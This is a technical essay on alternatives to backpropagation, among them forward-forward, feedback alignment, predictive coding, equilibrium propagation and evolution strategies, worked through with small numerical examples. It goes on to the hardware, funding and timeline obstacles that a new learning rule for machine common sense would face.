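One reason is that the brain seems unable to do backpropagation. In the earlier example of a network with weights of 0.5 and 3, the error signal had to be multiplied by 3 on its way back to the first weight. A computer can look this number up, but a synapse in the brain normally carries signals in one direction, so the error would have to return through a different connection. That connection would also need a strength of 3, and would have to change to 3.01 as soon as the forward one did. Nobody knows how a brain could keep trillions of such pairs matched. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) call this the weight transport problem in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. They also point out that backpropagation's error signal travels through the network without affecting the neurons'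 activity, which doesn't fit any known feedback mechanism in the brain.

Hinton's main objection was that the brain can't stop to run backpropagation, because new images keep arriving from the eyes. To learn from video this way, a recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself) has to store what happened at each moment and then work backwards through the whole sequence.

None of this shows that machines need a learning rule other than backpropagation. People have common sense, so the brain's learning rule must be good enough to produce it when combined with the brain's structure and whatever evolution built in. That doesn't mean backpropagation is inadequate, even if the brain can't use it.

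Backpropagation also uses a lot of memory and energy, partly because the computer has to store the activations from the forward pass. Hinton told GV that he would like a toaster that people could talk to, with a chip that costs $2 and runs on a few watts. The analog circuits that might make this possible don't behave exactly as their designers specify, so nobody could calculate exact derivatives for them. This is a reason to want a more efficient rule, but if that rule produced the same weights, the machine would have the same common sense. More efficient training could bring common sense sooner by letting developers train bigger models on more video, but replacing backpropagation still wouldn't be necessary.

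The third complaint, that networks are poor at learning continually, has more to do with common sense. People learn new things all day without losing what they already know, but a network that trains only on new material tends to forget the old. Two weights are again enough to show why. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results:

- It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights equal to 1.
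- It then trains on a new example, in which the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. The second input is 0, so only the first weight changes, and it rises to 3.
- When both inputs are 1 again, the network now answers 3 + 1 = 4.

Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answer to both questions, so the network had room for both facts, but training on the new example alone did nothing to preserve the old one. Developers usually avoid the problem by mixing old and new data during training and keeping the weights fixed once the model is in use.

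Someone who moves into a new house learns within a day which step is loose and which tap runs hot. A household robot with fixed weights has to remember such things another way, such as by writing notes. That can work well. GPT-6 Astra kept notes on unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and needed fewer moves than most people, without changing its weights. It is much less clear whether notes would be enough for physical skills, since it is hard to write down how to hold a slippery plate.

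Replacing backpropagation wouldn't necessarily stop forgetting, either. Any rule that reduces only the error on the newest example could also raise the first weight to 3. To stop forgetting, researchers have to change which errors training reduces or how freely old weights can move, and they can make both changes while keeping backpropagation.

Hinton's preferred remedy, fast weights, is of this kind. When GV asked what was missing from AI, he described a second set of weights, laid over the ordinary ones, that adapts quickly and then fades. These would serve as short-term memory, while the ordinary weights held long-term knowledge. In 2016 he and Jimmy Ba had used fast weights to combine information from several glances at an image, a method he later recognised as a very simple version of the transformer. Present chips are poorly suited to fast weights because they save time by applying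 the same weights to many examples at once. But fast weights could work alongside backpropagation, which would still train the ordinary weights.

### How the forward-forward algorithm works

Hinton's algorithm replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real data and one on false data. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes how it learns from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits:

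1. The program writes the correct label onto an image, such as "7" onto a picture of a seven. This is the positive example. It makes a negative example by writing a wrong label, such as "3", onto the picture.
2. In the first pass, the positive example enters the network. The first layer calculates its activities, and the program adds up their squares. This sum is the layer's goodness.
3. The program adjusts that layer's weights to push its goodness above a threshold.
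4. It rescales the activities to a standard length and sends them to the next layer, which repeats the procedure.
5. In the second pass, the negative example enters the network, and the program adjusts each layer's weights to push its goodness below the threshold.

For a layer with activities y₁, y₂ and so on, the goodness G and the layer's estimate p that the example is positive are

G = y₁² + y₂² + …

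p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θ − G))

where θ is the threshold. Take a layer with two units and a threshold of 3. If a positive example gives activities of 2 and 1, then G = 4 + 1 = 5 and p is 0.88. If the negative example gives 1 and 1, then G = 1 + 1 = 2 and p is 0.27. The layer already leans the right way in both cases, and training pushes the two estimates towards 1 and 0.

With the usual loss for a yes-or-no decision, each weight changes on a positive example by

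step size × (1 − p) × 2 × activity of the unit × input to the weight

For the unit with activity 2, an input of 1 and a step size of 0.1, this gives 0.1 × 0.12 × 2 × 2 × 1, or about 0.05. On a negative example, the program replaces 1 − p with p and subtracts the result. The formula uses only values available within the layer. The algorithm still uses a derivative, but only for one layer at a time, so no error has to pass back through other layers' weights. The computer also doesn't have to store activations for a backward pass, and *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason the algorithm needs less memory.

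The rescaling in step 4 stops the next layer from getting the answer just from the size of the activities it receives. *Mono-Forward* (2025) explains that without rescaling, the layer might learn only to copy those activities. In the example, dividing by the length turns (2, 1) into (0.89, 0.45) and (1, 1) into (0.71, 0.71). Both now have a goodness of 1, so the next layer has to learn something new from the pattern.

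To classify a new image of a digit, the program runs once with each of the ten labels and picks the label with the highest total goodness. The same method would take a hundred thousand runs to choose each word from a language model's vocabulary. Hinton also tried a method that needs only one run per image, but it was less accurate.

A more basic weakness is that earlier layers learn without feedback from later ones. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes forward-forward as fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, instead of one network with many. The design also lacks a theory. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) notes that nobody had derived the sum of squares, or the rescaling, from a model of the decision the layer is meant to make.

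Hinton's 2022 paper compared the algorithm with backpropagation on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories:

| Test | Forward-forward errors | Backpropagation errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 1.4% | about 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41% | 37–39% |

On MNIST, the forward-forward network needed about three times as many passes through the training data as backpropagation to reach this result. Other researchers have found larger gaps in accuracy. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation* reports only around 92% accuracy for forward-forward on MNIST, and *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) finds that it tends to lag on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10. Hinton's CIFAR-10 comparison also used networks without the weight sharing that helps convolutional networks recognise images so well. With weight sharing, backpropagation gets the error below 5%.

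Matching backpropagation on MNIST is therefore only a first test. Hinton compares MNIST to the fruit fly in genetics, a quick way to test an idea, and says that anyone whose algorithm fails on it should be very suspicious. Around 2005, his group trained networks without any backpropagation that did slightly better on MNIST than the best rival method at the time. Researchers still switched to backpropagation when they moved on to larger problems.

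### Other substitutes for the backward pass

Feedback alignment keeps the backward pass but sends the error through fixed random weights, so the brain would not have to match its connections in pairs. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5 and 3, suppose the random feedback weight is 2. The first weight's gradient becomes −1 × 2 × 2 = −4 instead of −6, which still points in the right direction. If the feedback weight is −2, the first weight moves the wrong way and the error grows at first. But as training continues in small steps, the second weight turns negative, after which the feedback helps. The method can work because the forward weights adapt to the feedback.

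Predictive coding replaces the backward pass with a period in which the network's activities settle. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and training fixes the input at 2 and the output at the right answer, 4. The middle value, m, adjusts to minimise the total squared error, (m − 1)² + (4 − 3m)², and settles at 1.3, leaving errors of 0.3 at the middle and 0.1 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error after it times the activity before it, which gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the first weight and 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13 for the second. Backpropagation would have changed them in the ratio 6 to 1, so the two methods roughly agree. But settling takes many small steps, and in the standard version the errors still pass back through the forward weights, so the weight transport problem remains.

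In equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, the network first settles with only the input fixed. Training then nudges the output slightly towards the right answer, and the network settles again. Each weight changes according to how much the product of the activities at its two ends has changed. If two units had activities of 0.5 and 0.4 before the nudge and 0.52 and 0.45 after it, the product rises from 0.2 to 0.234, so the connection between them gets stronger. A physical circuit could do the settling by itself, which makes the method attractive for low-power chips. Bartunov and colleagues object to this whole family of methods as theories of the brain, because a brain that has to act in real time probably can't wait for its activity to settle.

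Evolution strategies have no backward pass of any kind. As *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) explains, the program makes many copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy on the task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × noise)

Suppose one copy of the two-weight network adds 0.1 to both weights and another subtracts 0.1 from both. Their outputs are 3.72 and 2.32, and the target is 4, so the weights should go up. But this pair doesn't show that the first weight matters six times as much as the second. To find that out, the program needs many copies with different noise, and the more weights there are, the more copies it needs. Evolution strategies change all the weights at once, unlike the cruder method of testing one weight at a time. Many chips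 can work in parallel, but each estimate is noisy.

### How far the alternatives scale

Bartunov and colleagues at DeepMind, with Hinton as a co-author, ran the best-known test of whether brain-like rules work on hard problems. They tried feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation, in which each layer receives a target for its activity instead of a gradient. To compute these targets, a second set of connections learns to run the network approximately in reverse. In the two-weight example, the reverse of multiplying by 3 is dividing by 3, so an output target of 4 becomes a middle target of 1.33, and the first weight learns to produce 1.33 instead of 1.

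Many of these methods did well on MNIST but significantly worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10. The gap was very large on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. Feedback alignment got about 93% of the ImageNet test images wrong and the best form of target propagation about 98%, compared with 71% for backpropagation in the same kind of network. The researchers had chosen the network designs to suit target propagation, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the alternatives.

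Within months, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) replied with tests of a method called sign-symmetry, in which the feedback connections copy only whether each forward weight is positive or negative. In the two-weight example, the error would go back through +1 instead of 3, so the first weight would move in the right direction but only a third as far. On ImageNet, sign-symmetry came close to backpropagation and did far better than feedback alignment. These tests used ordinary convolutional networks, whereas Bartunov and colleagues had avoided weight sharing because the brain can't do it. So part of the failure Bartunov and colleagues found came from their networks rather than the learning rules. Still, sign-symmetry succeeded by getting closer to backpropagation, and to use it the brain would have to keep the signs of its paired connections matched.

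The largest recent results come from evolution strategies. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which produces the noise with much less computation. The noise for a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would normally consist of a million random numbers. EGGROLL can build it from two lists of 1,000 numbers by multiplying every entry in one list by every entry in the other. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates how much this shortcut increases the variance of the estimate. For a table with m rows and n columns, the variance is proportional to mn + 1 with ordinary noise, and the shortcut adds 2(m + n + 1) to that figure. With a thousand rows and columns, the figure rises from 1,000,001 to 1,004,003, an increase of 0.4%.

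*EGGROLL, Unrolled* used evolution strategies to adjust existing language models for particular tasks. The largest had 14 billion weights, tens of thousands of times more than a typical MNIST network. The paper found statistically significant gains at equal running time in eleven of fourteen experimental settings, or nine after correcting for the number of comparisons. But nearly all of the models' knowledge came from earlier training with backpropagation. The original EGGROLL paper did train a language model from scratch, though a very small one.

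The same formula shows why training from scratch is harder. The variance grows with the number of weights, so an untrained network needs a huge number of noisy copies. A trained model may need only a small adjustment, which many different changes would achieve. Forward-forward is not nearly as advanced. In 2026 researchers were still reporting its accuracy on MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures.

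### Whether common sense needs a new learning rule

Backpropagation has already been enough for common sense in language. In February 2022, Hinton still cited Winograd sentences as proof that networks didn't understand things properly. He told AIhub that once networks could handle these sentences, it would be quite hard to deny that they understood. Models trained by backpropagation now handle them, along with most everyday questions.

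The case for a new learning rule is stronger for the physical world, and Hinton made the best version of it in the same interview. He estimated that a person's eyes come to rest on something about 10 billion times in a lifetime. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, or about 10,000 for each of these fixations. By contrast, Meta trained Llama3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion word fragments, or nearly 1,900 per weight. Backpropagation is very good at storing a lot of information in few weights. Hinton noted that a few billion weights can hold a fair ability to translate between 50 languages, and that this many synapses would fit into one or two points of a brain scan. He argued that the brain has synapses to spare but that gaining experience is dangerous, because "that involves possibly getting killed", so the brain needs a rule that learns as much as possible from each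 experience.

Common sense about objects also seems to need a learning rule that requires less data than backpropagation. A four-year-old has made fewer than 200 million eye fixations, at three a second. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video and could still hardly distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Robots usually need hundreds of demonstrations to learn a task, and no company can demonstrate every accident that might happen in a kitchen. If backpropagation always needs this much data, it may never produce machines that can cope with situations nobody recorded.

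Hinton has since weakened this argument. At the MIT panel he said that people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing. When a large language model and the undergraduate both start on a new task, the difference in how much data they need is much smaller, because both bring a lot of earlier knowledge. Astra's results on unfamiliar games support him, since it learned each game from a few moves, using abilities it had gained through slow training.

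He had also tried backpropagation under something like the brain's conditions. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so he gave a network roughly half a billion weights to match the brain's ratio of synapses to fixations. It still learned to recognise the digits. Backpropagation can therefore work with far more weights than examples, although this experiment doesn't show that it learns as much from each example as a brain would.

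The learning rule is only one possible cause of the remaining gap in physical learning. A child and V-JEPA 2 also differ in their bodies, starting knowledge, network structure and whether they can choose what to look at. To test the effect of the learning rule alone, researchers would have to train the same network on the same experience with two different rules. When Bartunov and colleagues made that kind of comparison on photographs, backpropagation performed much better. No published result appears to show another rule doing better than backpropagation on a test of common sense.

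There is no good evidence that common sense requires a new learning rule, and there is good evidence that everyday knowledge in language doesn't. Whether physical common sense requires one is still an open question, because no system has achieved it with any rule. Evidence for a new rule could come from a robot that used one to learn to spread jam from three demonstrations, if an otherwise identical robot trained by backpropagation needed three hundred.

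## Why a replacement would take longer than writing its software

If researchers found a learning rule that taught machines physical common sense better than backpropagation does, writing the program would be the quick part. Neural-network programs are short. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) lists six that represented 95% of the demand for running trained networks in Google's data centres, and each has only 100 to 1,500 lines of code. A small team could write and debug a program of that size in three months, and AI coding agents could do it sooner. Developing that program into a widely used system could take another two years or ten, depending mostly on whether the rule runs on existing chips.

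### The steps and how long they take

A replacement for backpropagation has to work in large networks as well as small ones. Several substitutes did well on MNIST's handwritten digits and then failed on ImageNet's photographs, so investors have good reason to wait for a full-sized test. There is no standard estimate of how long it takes to reach that scale. The nearest case is the transformer, a new network design introduced in 2017 that still used backpropagation. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, about three years later.

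During those years, researchers also learned how to train transformers well. Every learning rule has settings that somebody must choose, such as the step size and the starting weights. In the network with two weights, for example, one update with a step size of 0.01 cuts the loss from 0.5 to about 0.2. A step size of 0.1 instead moves the weights to 1.1 and 3.1, so the output overshoots to 6.82 and the loss rises to about 4. Someone who tried only the larger step would think the learning rule was useless.

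Researchers have spent decades finding good settings for backpropagation, and many wouldn't carry over to a new learning rule. Correcting a single choice can take most of a year. For example, Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, and the version that corrected its loss came out nine months later. The schedule below splits the transformer's three years into two for the proof and one for tuning.

A rule that needs a new kind of chip also needs new versions of libraries (ready-made code for common operations) and compilers (which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip). Google's engineers fitted this work into a 15-month project for their first tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, by keeping its software compatible with what they already used. By contrast, Intel introduced Loihi, a brain-inspired chip, in 2017. More than eight years later, *Neuromorphic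 Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists software as one of the main things holding back Loihi's successor, Loihi 2.

Developing a new generation of chips takes two to three years and $30–80 million, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). In a roughly similar recent case, SiMa.ai, which makes low-power chips for robots, drones and cars, raised $150 million in September for hardware due in 2028, according to *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge* (Dina, 2026). These times assume that manufacturers already know how to make the chip. For hardware based on new materials, Hooker estimates 10 to 20 years.

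The last step is to install the chips in data centres. Meta announced its Hyperion site in Louisiana in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the first phase to open in January 2028, about three years later.

| Step | Length in months | One after another | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program | 3 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Prove it at large scale | 24 | 3–27 | 3–27 |
| Work out the tuning | 12 | 27–39 | 15–27 |
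| Write libraries and compilers | 18 | 39–57 | 27–45 |
| Design and make the chips | 30 | 57–87 | 15–45 |
| Build the data centres | 36 | 87–123 | 27–63 |

The steps take 123 months if done one after another, or 41 times as long as writing the program. If they overlap, they take 63 months, or 21 times as long. If work began in January 2027, the new systems would be running in spring 2037 without overlap, or in spring 2032 with it. A rule that needed no new chips or buildings could be ready after 27 months, in spring 2029.

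In the overlapping version, a company starts designing chips halfway through the proof but waits for the result before it builds. This divides the risk sensibly, because a chip design costs tens of millions of dollars and a large data centre costs tens of billions. The durations are illustrative. Laboratories have far more compute than they did in 2017, so they might finish the proof in much less than two years. The rule might also fail the proof.

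### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks eventually won this lottery. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, does only a few at a time and spends a lot of time fetching numbers from memory. A graphics card does thousands at once. Google's first TPU had 65,536 multipliers, so it could do a million multiplications in 16 rounds.

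Hardware can limit which experiments people are able to run. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. Hooker notes that researchers solved the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics cards in a paper published a year later.

Capsule networks, which Hinton helped to develop, were meant to be better at recognising how the parts of an object fit together and at coping with rotated objects. They use some unusual operations that run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on graphics cards and TPUs, which chip designers have optimised for multiplying large tables of numbers. Few people could afford to test capsule networks at full size, so nobody knows whether they would have worked well.

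In *The next substrate for intelligence*, Krishnamoorthy describes a self-reinforcing loop in which researchers use matrix multiplication because current chips do it well, and chip makers improve it because researchers use it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that as chips become more specialised for transformers, alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by gradually refining all of it, may never get efficient hardware.

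A weakness of the argument, which Hooker acknowledges, is that we can rarely tell how an idea would have done on different hardware, so it is hard to show that hardware held it back. Most ideas that run badly on graphics cards probably wouldn't have done well on other hardware either.

Still, some substitutes for backpropagation suit today's chips better than others. Evolution strategies and the forward-forward algorithm can use them because they mostly multiply tables of numbers. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation have to wait for a network's activities to settle, which wastes much of a graphics card's speed. If one of these slower methods were the right one for common sense, it would look worse than it is in tests on today's chips.

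### Mortal computation

Hinton's idea of mortal computation ties learning to hardware much more tightly. A digital chip stores each number as a pattern of 0s and 1s and multiplies by switching large numbers of transistors. An analogue chip can multiply using the electrical properties of its components. If the weight is how easily a component conducts electricity and the input is a voltage, the current through the component equals the input times the weight. Currents that meet in one wire add up. With weights of 0.5 and 3 and inputs of 2 and 1, the wire carries 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 4 units of current, so the circuit does two multiplications and an addition in one step.

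The possible energy savings are large. Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, while racks of AI hardware draw thousands of times more. A digital computer at room temperature must also use at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit, a minimum set by Landauer's principle. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks*, shows that analogue networks can operate under markedly different constraints. However, present digital chips use far more than the Landauer minimum, so it is not yet what makes AI expensive.

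No two chips made from cheap, imprecise components are alike. Suppose the network that should turn an input of 2 into an output of 4 is trained on chip A, where the first component conducts 25% more than it is set to. Training finds that settings of 0.8 and 2 work, because the real first weight is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. On chip B, the first component conducts 25% less than it is set to. With the same settings, the real first weight is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the output is 2 × 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. Two digital chips would give the same output as each other, because a setting of 0.8 produces a weight of 0.8 on both.

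What chip A has learned is therefore useful only on chip A and is lost when the chip breaks, which is why Hinton calls the computation mortal. Such a chip also needs a learning rule that works without an accurate description of the chip, which rules out ordinary backpropagation. Engineers could measure every component and correct for the differences, but doing this for billions of weights would cancel some of the savings.

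Copies of a digital model can also share what they learn. If training on one set of data would raise a weight by 0.06 in one copy, and training on different data would raise it by 0.02 in another, both copies can raise it by the average, 0.04. Hinton thinks chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because thousands of copies can train on different data and average their changes.

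A mortal system has to teach a pupil instead of copying its weights. The pupil sees the teacher's answers and trains itself to imitate them, which Hinton describes as "a slow and painful process". A model with eight billion 16-bit weights can pass on 128 billion bits by copying them. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so a pupil that sees only the teacher's chosen words needs at least 7.7 billion of them to receive as much information. Copying is still far easier even though teachers can convey more by giving the probability of every possible word, and much of what is in the weights may not be worth passing on.

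Sharing is especially valuable for physical common sense, because experience with real objects is scarce. If a digital robot in one kitchen learns that a wet glass slips, every robot of that model can have that knowledge the next morning. Each mortal robot would have to learn it from its own experience or from a teacher. A mortal design would also add a step to the schedule, since every chip would need its own training after it left the factory. A hundred thousand chips could train at the same time, but each would need energy and a teacher.

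### Slow and fast cases

Backpropagation is the best-known example of a long delay. Hinton and his colleagues published their paper in 1986, but the method didn't decisively outperform its rivals until 2012. Hooker traces the idea back even further, to 1963. In the 1980s most specialised AI computers ran logic programs. A few companies and laboratories built chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but they couldn't afford to keep improving the chips without a consumer market. Neural networks also had no obviously suitable programming language until Matlab in 1992, and Torch, a library for them, appeared only in 2002.

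Chips explain only part of the 26 years. Researchers were trying graphics cards for neural networks by 2004, eight years before the breakthrough, but they also needed large collections of labelled pictures, such as ImageNet.

Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips have also developed slowly. Most of them have units that send brief pulses only when there is something to signal, and they keep memory close to the circuits that use it, which saves energy on moving data. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million such units and 256 million connections, according to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025). It drew about 0.065 watts. Twelve years later, no neuromorphic chip can run a language model as large as the ones leading companies use. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the largest language models built from pulsing units at a hundredth to a thousandth of that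 size.

The main problems for TrueNorth and Loihi, which are digital and therefore not mortal, are software and training. Without some workaround, backpropagation can't train units that either send a pulse or don't. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, most neuromorphic chips still run networks trained on graphics cards or other conventional hardware. One of these chips is NorthPole, TrueNorth's successor, which IBM has moved towards production. Such chips are unlikely to be used in data centres soon, according to the review, and are much better suited to robots and small devices. They could be enough for common sense in a kitchen if conventional chips did the learning.

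Google built its first TPU much faster. In 2013 the company calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. Engineers then designed, tested, built and installed the TPU in 15 months. Jouppi and colleagues explain that they saved time by designing the chip only to run networks trained on other machines, making it plug into existing servers like a graphics card, and leaving out a feature for skipping zeros. But Google had been discussing special chips since 2006. It didn't start a project for seven years because the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on spare capacity.

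The transformer needed no new chips. Earlier language networks read a text one word after another, so a thousand words took a thousand steps. During training, a transformer can process all the words at once, which is the kind of work graphics cards do best. It took over language software within about three years.

| Case | New method? | New chips? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | yes | yes | 26 years |
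| Neuromorphic chips | yes | yes | 12 years so far |
| Google's first TPU | no | yes | 15 months |
| Transformer | yes | no | 3 years |

The long delays come when a new method also needs new chips, because nobody wants to pay for the chips until someone has proved the method, which can't be done at full size without them. New chips can come quickly when the programs for them already exist, and a new method can spread quickly when it runs on chips people already own.

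In that situation, even the overlapping schedule is too optimistic, because it assumes that existing chips can run the proof. If they can't, new chips have to be made before the proof can start. Writing the program, making the chips, proving the method and building the data centres then take 3 + 30 + 24 + 36 = 93 months, or almost eight years. Somebody has to fund the first 33 months without proof that the method works.

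Four cases are a small sample, and neither of the fast ones replaced backpropagation. The closest thing to a new learning rule on existing chips is the recent work on evolution strategies. Researchers have already used them on language models with billions of weights, but mainly to adjust models already trained with backpropagation.

### Money for unconventional chips

Some investors are funding new methods and new chips together. Unconventional AI, a California company that wants to make AI chips a thousand times more energy-efficient, raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Its founder, Naveen Rao, previously sold a chip company to Intel and a software company to Databricks.

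The company's chips will compute with oscillators, circuits that swing back and forth like metronomes. Connected oscillators pull one another into rhythm, which the Kuramoto model describes with one equation for each:

rate of turning of oscillator i = ωᵢ + sum over j of Kᵢⱼ × sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θ is an oscillator's position in its cycle, ωᵢ is its natural speed and Kᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from oscillator j to oscillator i. If one oscillator is at 0° and its neighbour is at 90°, the sine is 1 and the first one speeds up by the full strength of the connection. When both are at the same position, the sine is 0 and the pull stops. The connection strengths serve as weights, so training means finding strengths that pull the oscillators into useful patterns.

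In June 2026 the company released Un-0, an image generator that works this way. The user chooses a category, which sets a small group of oscillators to a particular pattern. These pull thousands of others from random positions into a new pattern, which a decoder turns into a picture. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* reports that on small ImageNet pictures, increasing the number of oscillators from 6,656 to 16,384 improved the standard quality score from 8.41 to 6.74, where lower is better. That is about as good as early image generators such as Google's BigGAN. The company acknowledges that conventional generators are still better.

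Un-0 ran as a simulation on ordinary chips, so it saved no energy itself. The company hadn't built a physical chip when Un-0 came out, and The Next Web called the thousandfold improvement a theoretical projection. Nellis (2026) reported in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* that by October the company had its first test chip and had nearly finished a second.

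Intel's plan is even longer. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said at a conference in San Francisco that he wanted to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. *Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, also has neuromorphic chips on the company's roadmap, along with chips that compute inside their memory. Even ten years from now is later than many AGI forecasts.

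Much more money goes to chips for existing methods. Etched, which makes hardware for running trained models, raised $1 billion in July and August, about twice the $475 million Unconventional AI has raised, according to EconoTimes' *Etched, Unconventional AI and Legora Disclose $2.075 Billion in Funding* (2026). Etched had already delivered its first rack to a customer and had contracts worth more than $1 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spend $475 million on capital projects about every six hours.

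### How a short downturn could stop a long project

When Unconventional AI raised $475 million, it expected to spend three years on research and to take five years to develop a product. If it spends $150 million a year, the money will last a little over three years, until early 2029, but the product isn't due until the end of 2030. If investors stopped funding such companies in 2028 and came back in 2030, the company would run out of money during the downturn, even though funding would return before the product was due. Its engineers would have found other jobs by then, and a new company would have to repeat much of the work. A two-year downturn could therefore delay such a product by far more than two years.

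Thinking Machines, for example, sold a computer with thousands of simple processors from the mid-1980s and went bankrupt after losing its DARPA funding. A large company can protect a project through a bad year, but Tan's plan would need Intel to fund it for 10 to 15 years in a row, probably through a change of chief executive.

Existing chips have an advantage even if investors stay keen, because their owners have already paid for them. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Over five years, a new one has to earn 38 ÷ 5 + 0.9 = $8.5 billion a year to repay its owner, while a finished one is worth running if it earns more than $0.9 billion a year. If a new kind of machine costs as much to build, it has to do more than nine times as much work to compete with finished data centres whose owners are desperate for customers, and a downturn would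 leave more owners in that position.

Lower energy use alone wouldn't make up for this. Servers for one gigawatt cost about $30 billion, and replacing the chips would save an owner less than $0.9 billion a year even if it cut the electricity bill to zero. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would still be worth having, because many sites can't get more power and the same gigawatt could do up to a thousand times as much work. A twofold or threefold gain probably wouldn't persuade anyone to switch.

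Chip makers also have to believe that a method will last. Hooker cites an estimate that a chip pays off only if people use it for the same purpose for more than three years. When new kinds of networks and training appear every year, building for matrix multiplication is safer because nearly all of them use it.

A downturn could help a learning rule that runs on existing chips. If data centres were half empty, a university group might be able to rent enough graphics cards for a large test that it couldn't afford in a boom.

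### Which steps AI can shorten

All these durations come from a time when people did the work, so they may not hold now that AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories and has started to design chips. *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (Dina, 2026) describes a company whose AI designs custom chips and checks the designs. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports another startup's claim that AI agents designed a new CPU architecture, Frostbite, from scratch. In tests before any chip existed, Frostbite reportedly delivered 4.59 times as much performance per watt as a simple conventional processor core, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 test programs that AI hadn't tuned for it.

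Unconventional AI's progress is stronger evidence because the company has a physical chip. It had planned on three years of research but had a chip within a year of raising its money, which Rao credits to AI tools. Production was the next obstacle. "We've got to build up the production bones," Rao told Nellis. The company bought NeuReality, an Israeli chip maker, to get about 40 people with experience turning designs into products.

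Faster design would save little time if the company had to build new data centres. If AI wrote the program instantly, the schedule would fall from 63 months to 60. Halving the time for the chips and their software would save nothing more, because the data centres finish last. Without AI's help, a company that put the new chips into existing buildings, as Google did with the TPU, would finish in 45 months. Halving the time for the chips and their software would then cut the total to 36 months, 27 of them for writing the program and proving the rule.

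Much of the remaining time goes to physical work. Patel (2026), in *What will computer chips look like in 2045?*, interviewed the Intel manager in charge of 14A, the company's next manufacturing process. 14A has been in development for more than three years and is still not in production. Making a chip takes about 2,000 steps, and engineers have to adjust each one until it works every time on thousands of wafers a week. AI can suggest adjustments, but someone still has to test them by running wafers through the factory.

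Chipmaking machines are also in short supply. AI compute has grown threefold a year for a decade, while Intel's technology chief told Patel that even with all the chipmaking tools that exist today, the company could only double its output of advanced chips. A new design would have to compete for factory time with chips that customers are already waiting for. Data centres also need concrete, electrical transformers and grid connections, which better chip-design software does not provide.

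The time needed for the large-scale proof is harder to estimate. AI systems doing the research could plan better experiments and find good settings sooner, perhaps cutting the two years to one or less. But they would compete with the experiments for the same chips, and a learning rule for physical common sense also needs experience gathered by robots, which can only collect it in real time.

AI may also make the hardware lottery worse. Thousands of automated researchers could test new learning rules in code and get results within hours, as long as the rules run well on existing chips. A rule that needed an analogue circuit could at best be simulated slowly, so a system that ranks ideas by early results would usually drop it.
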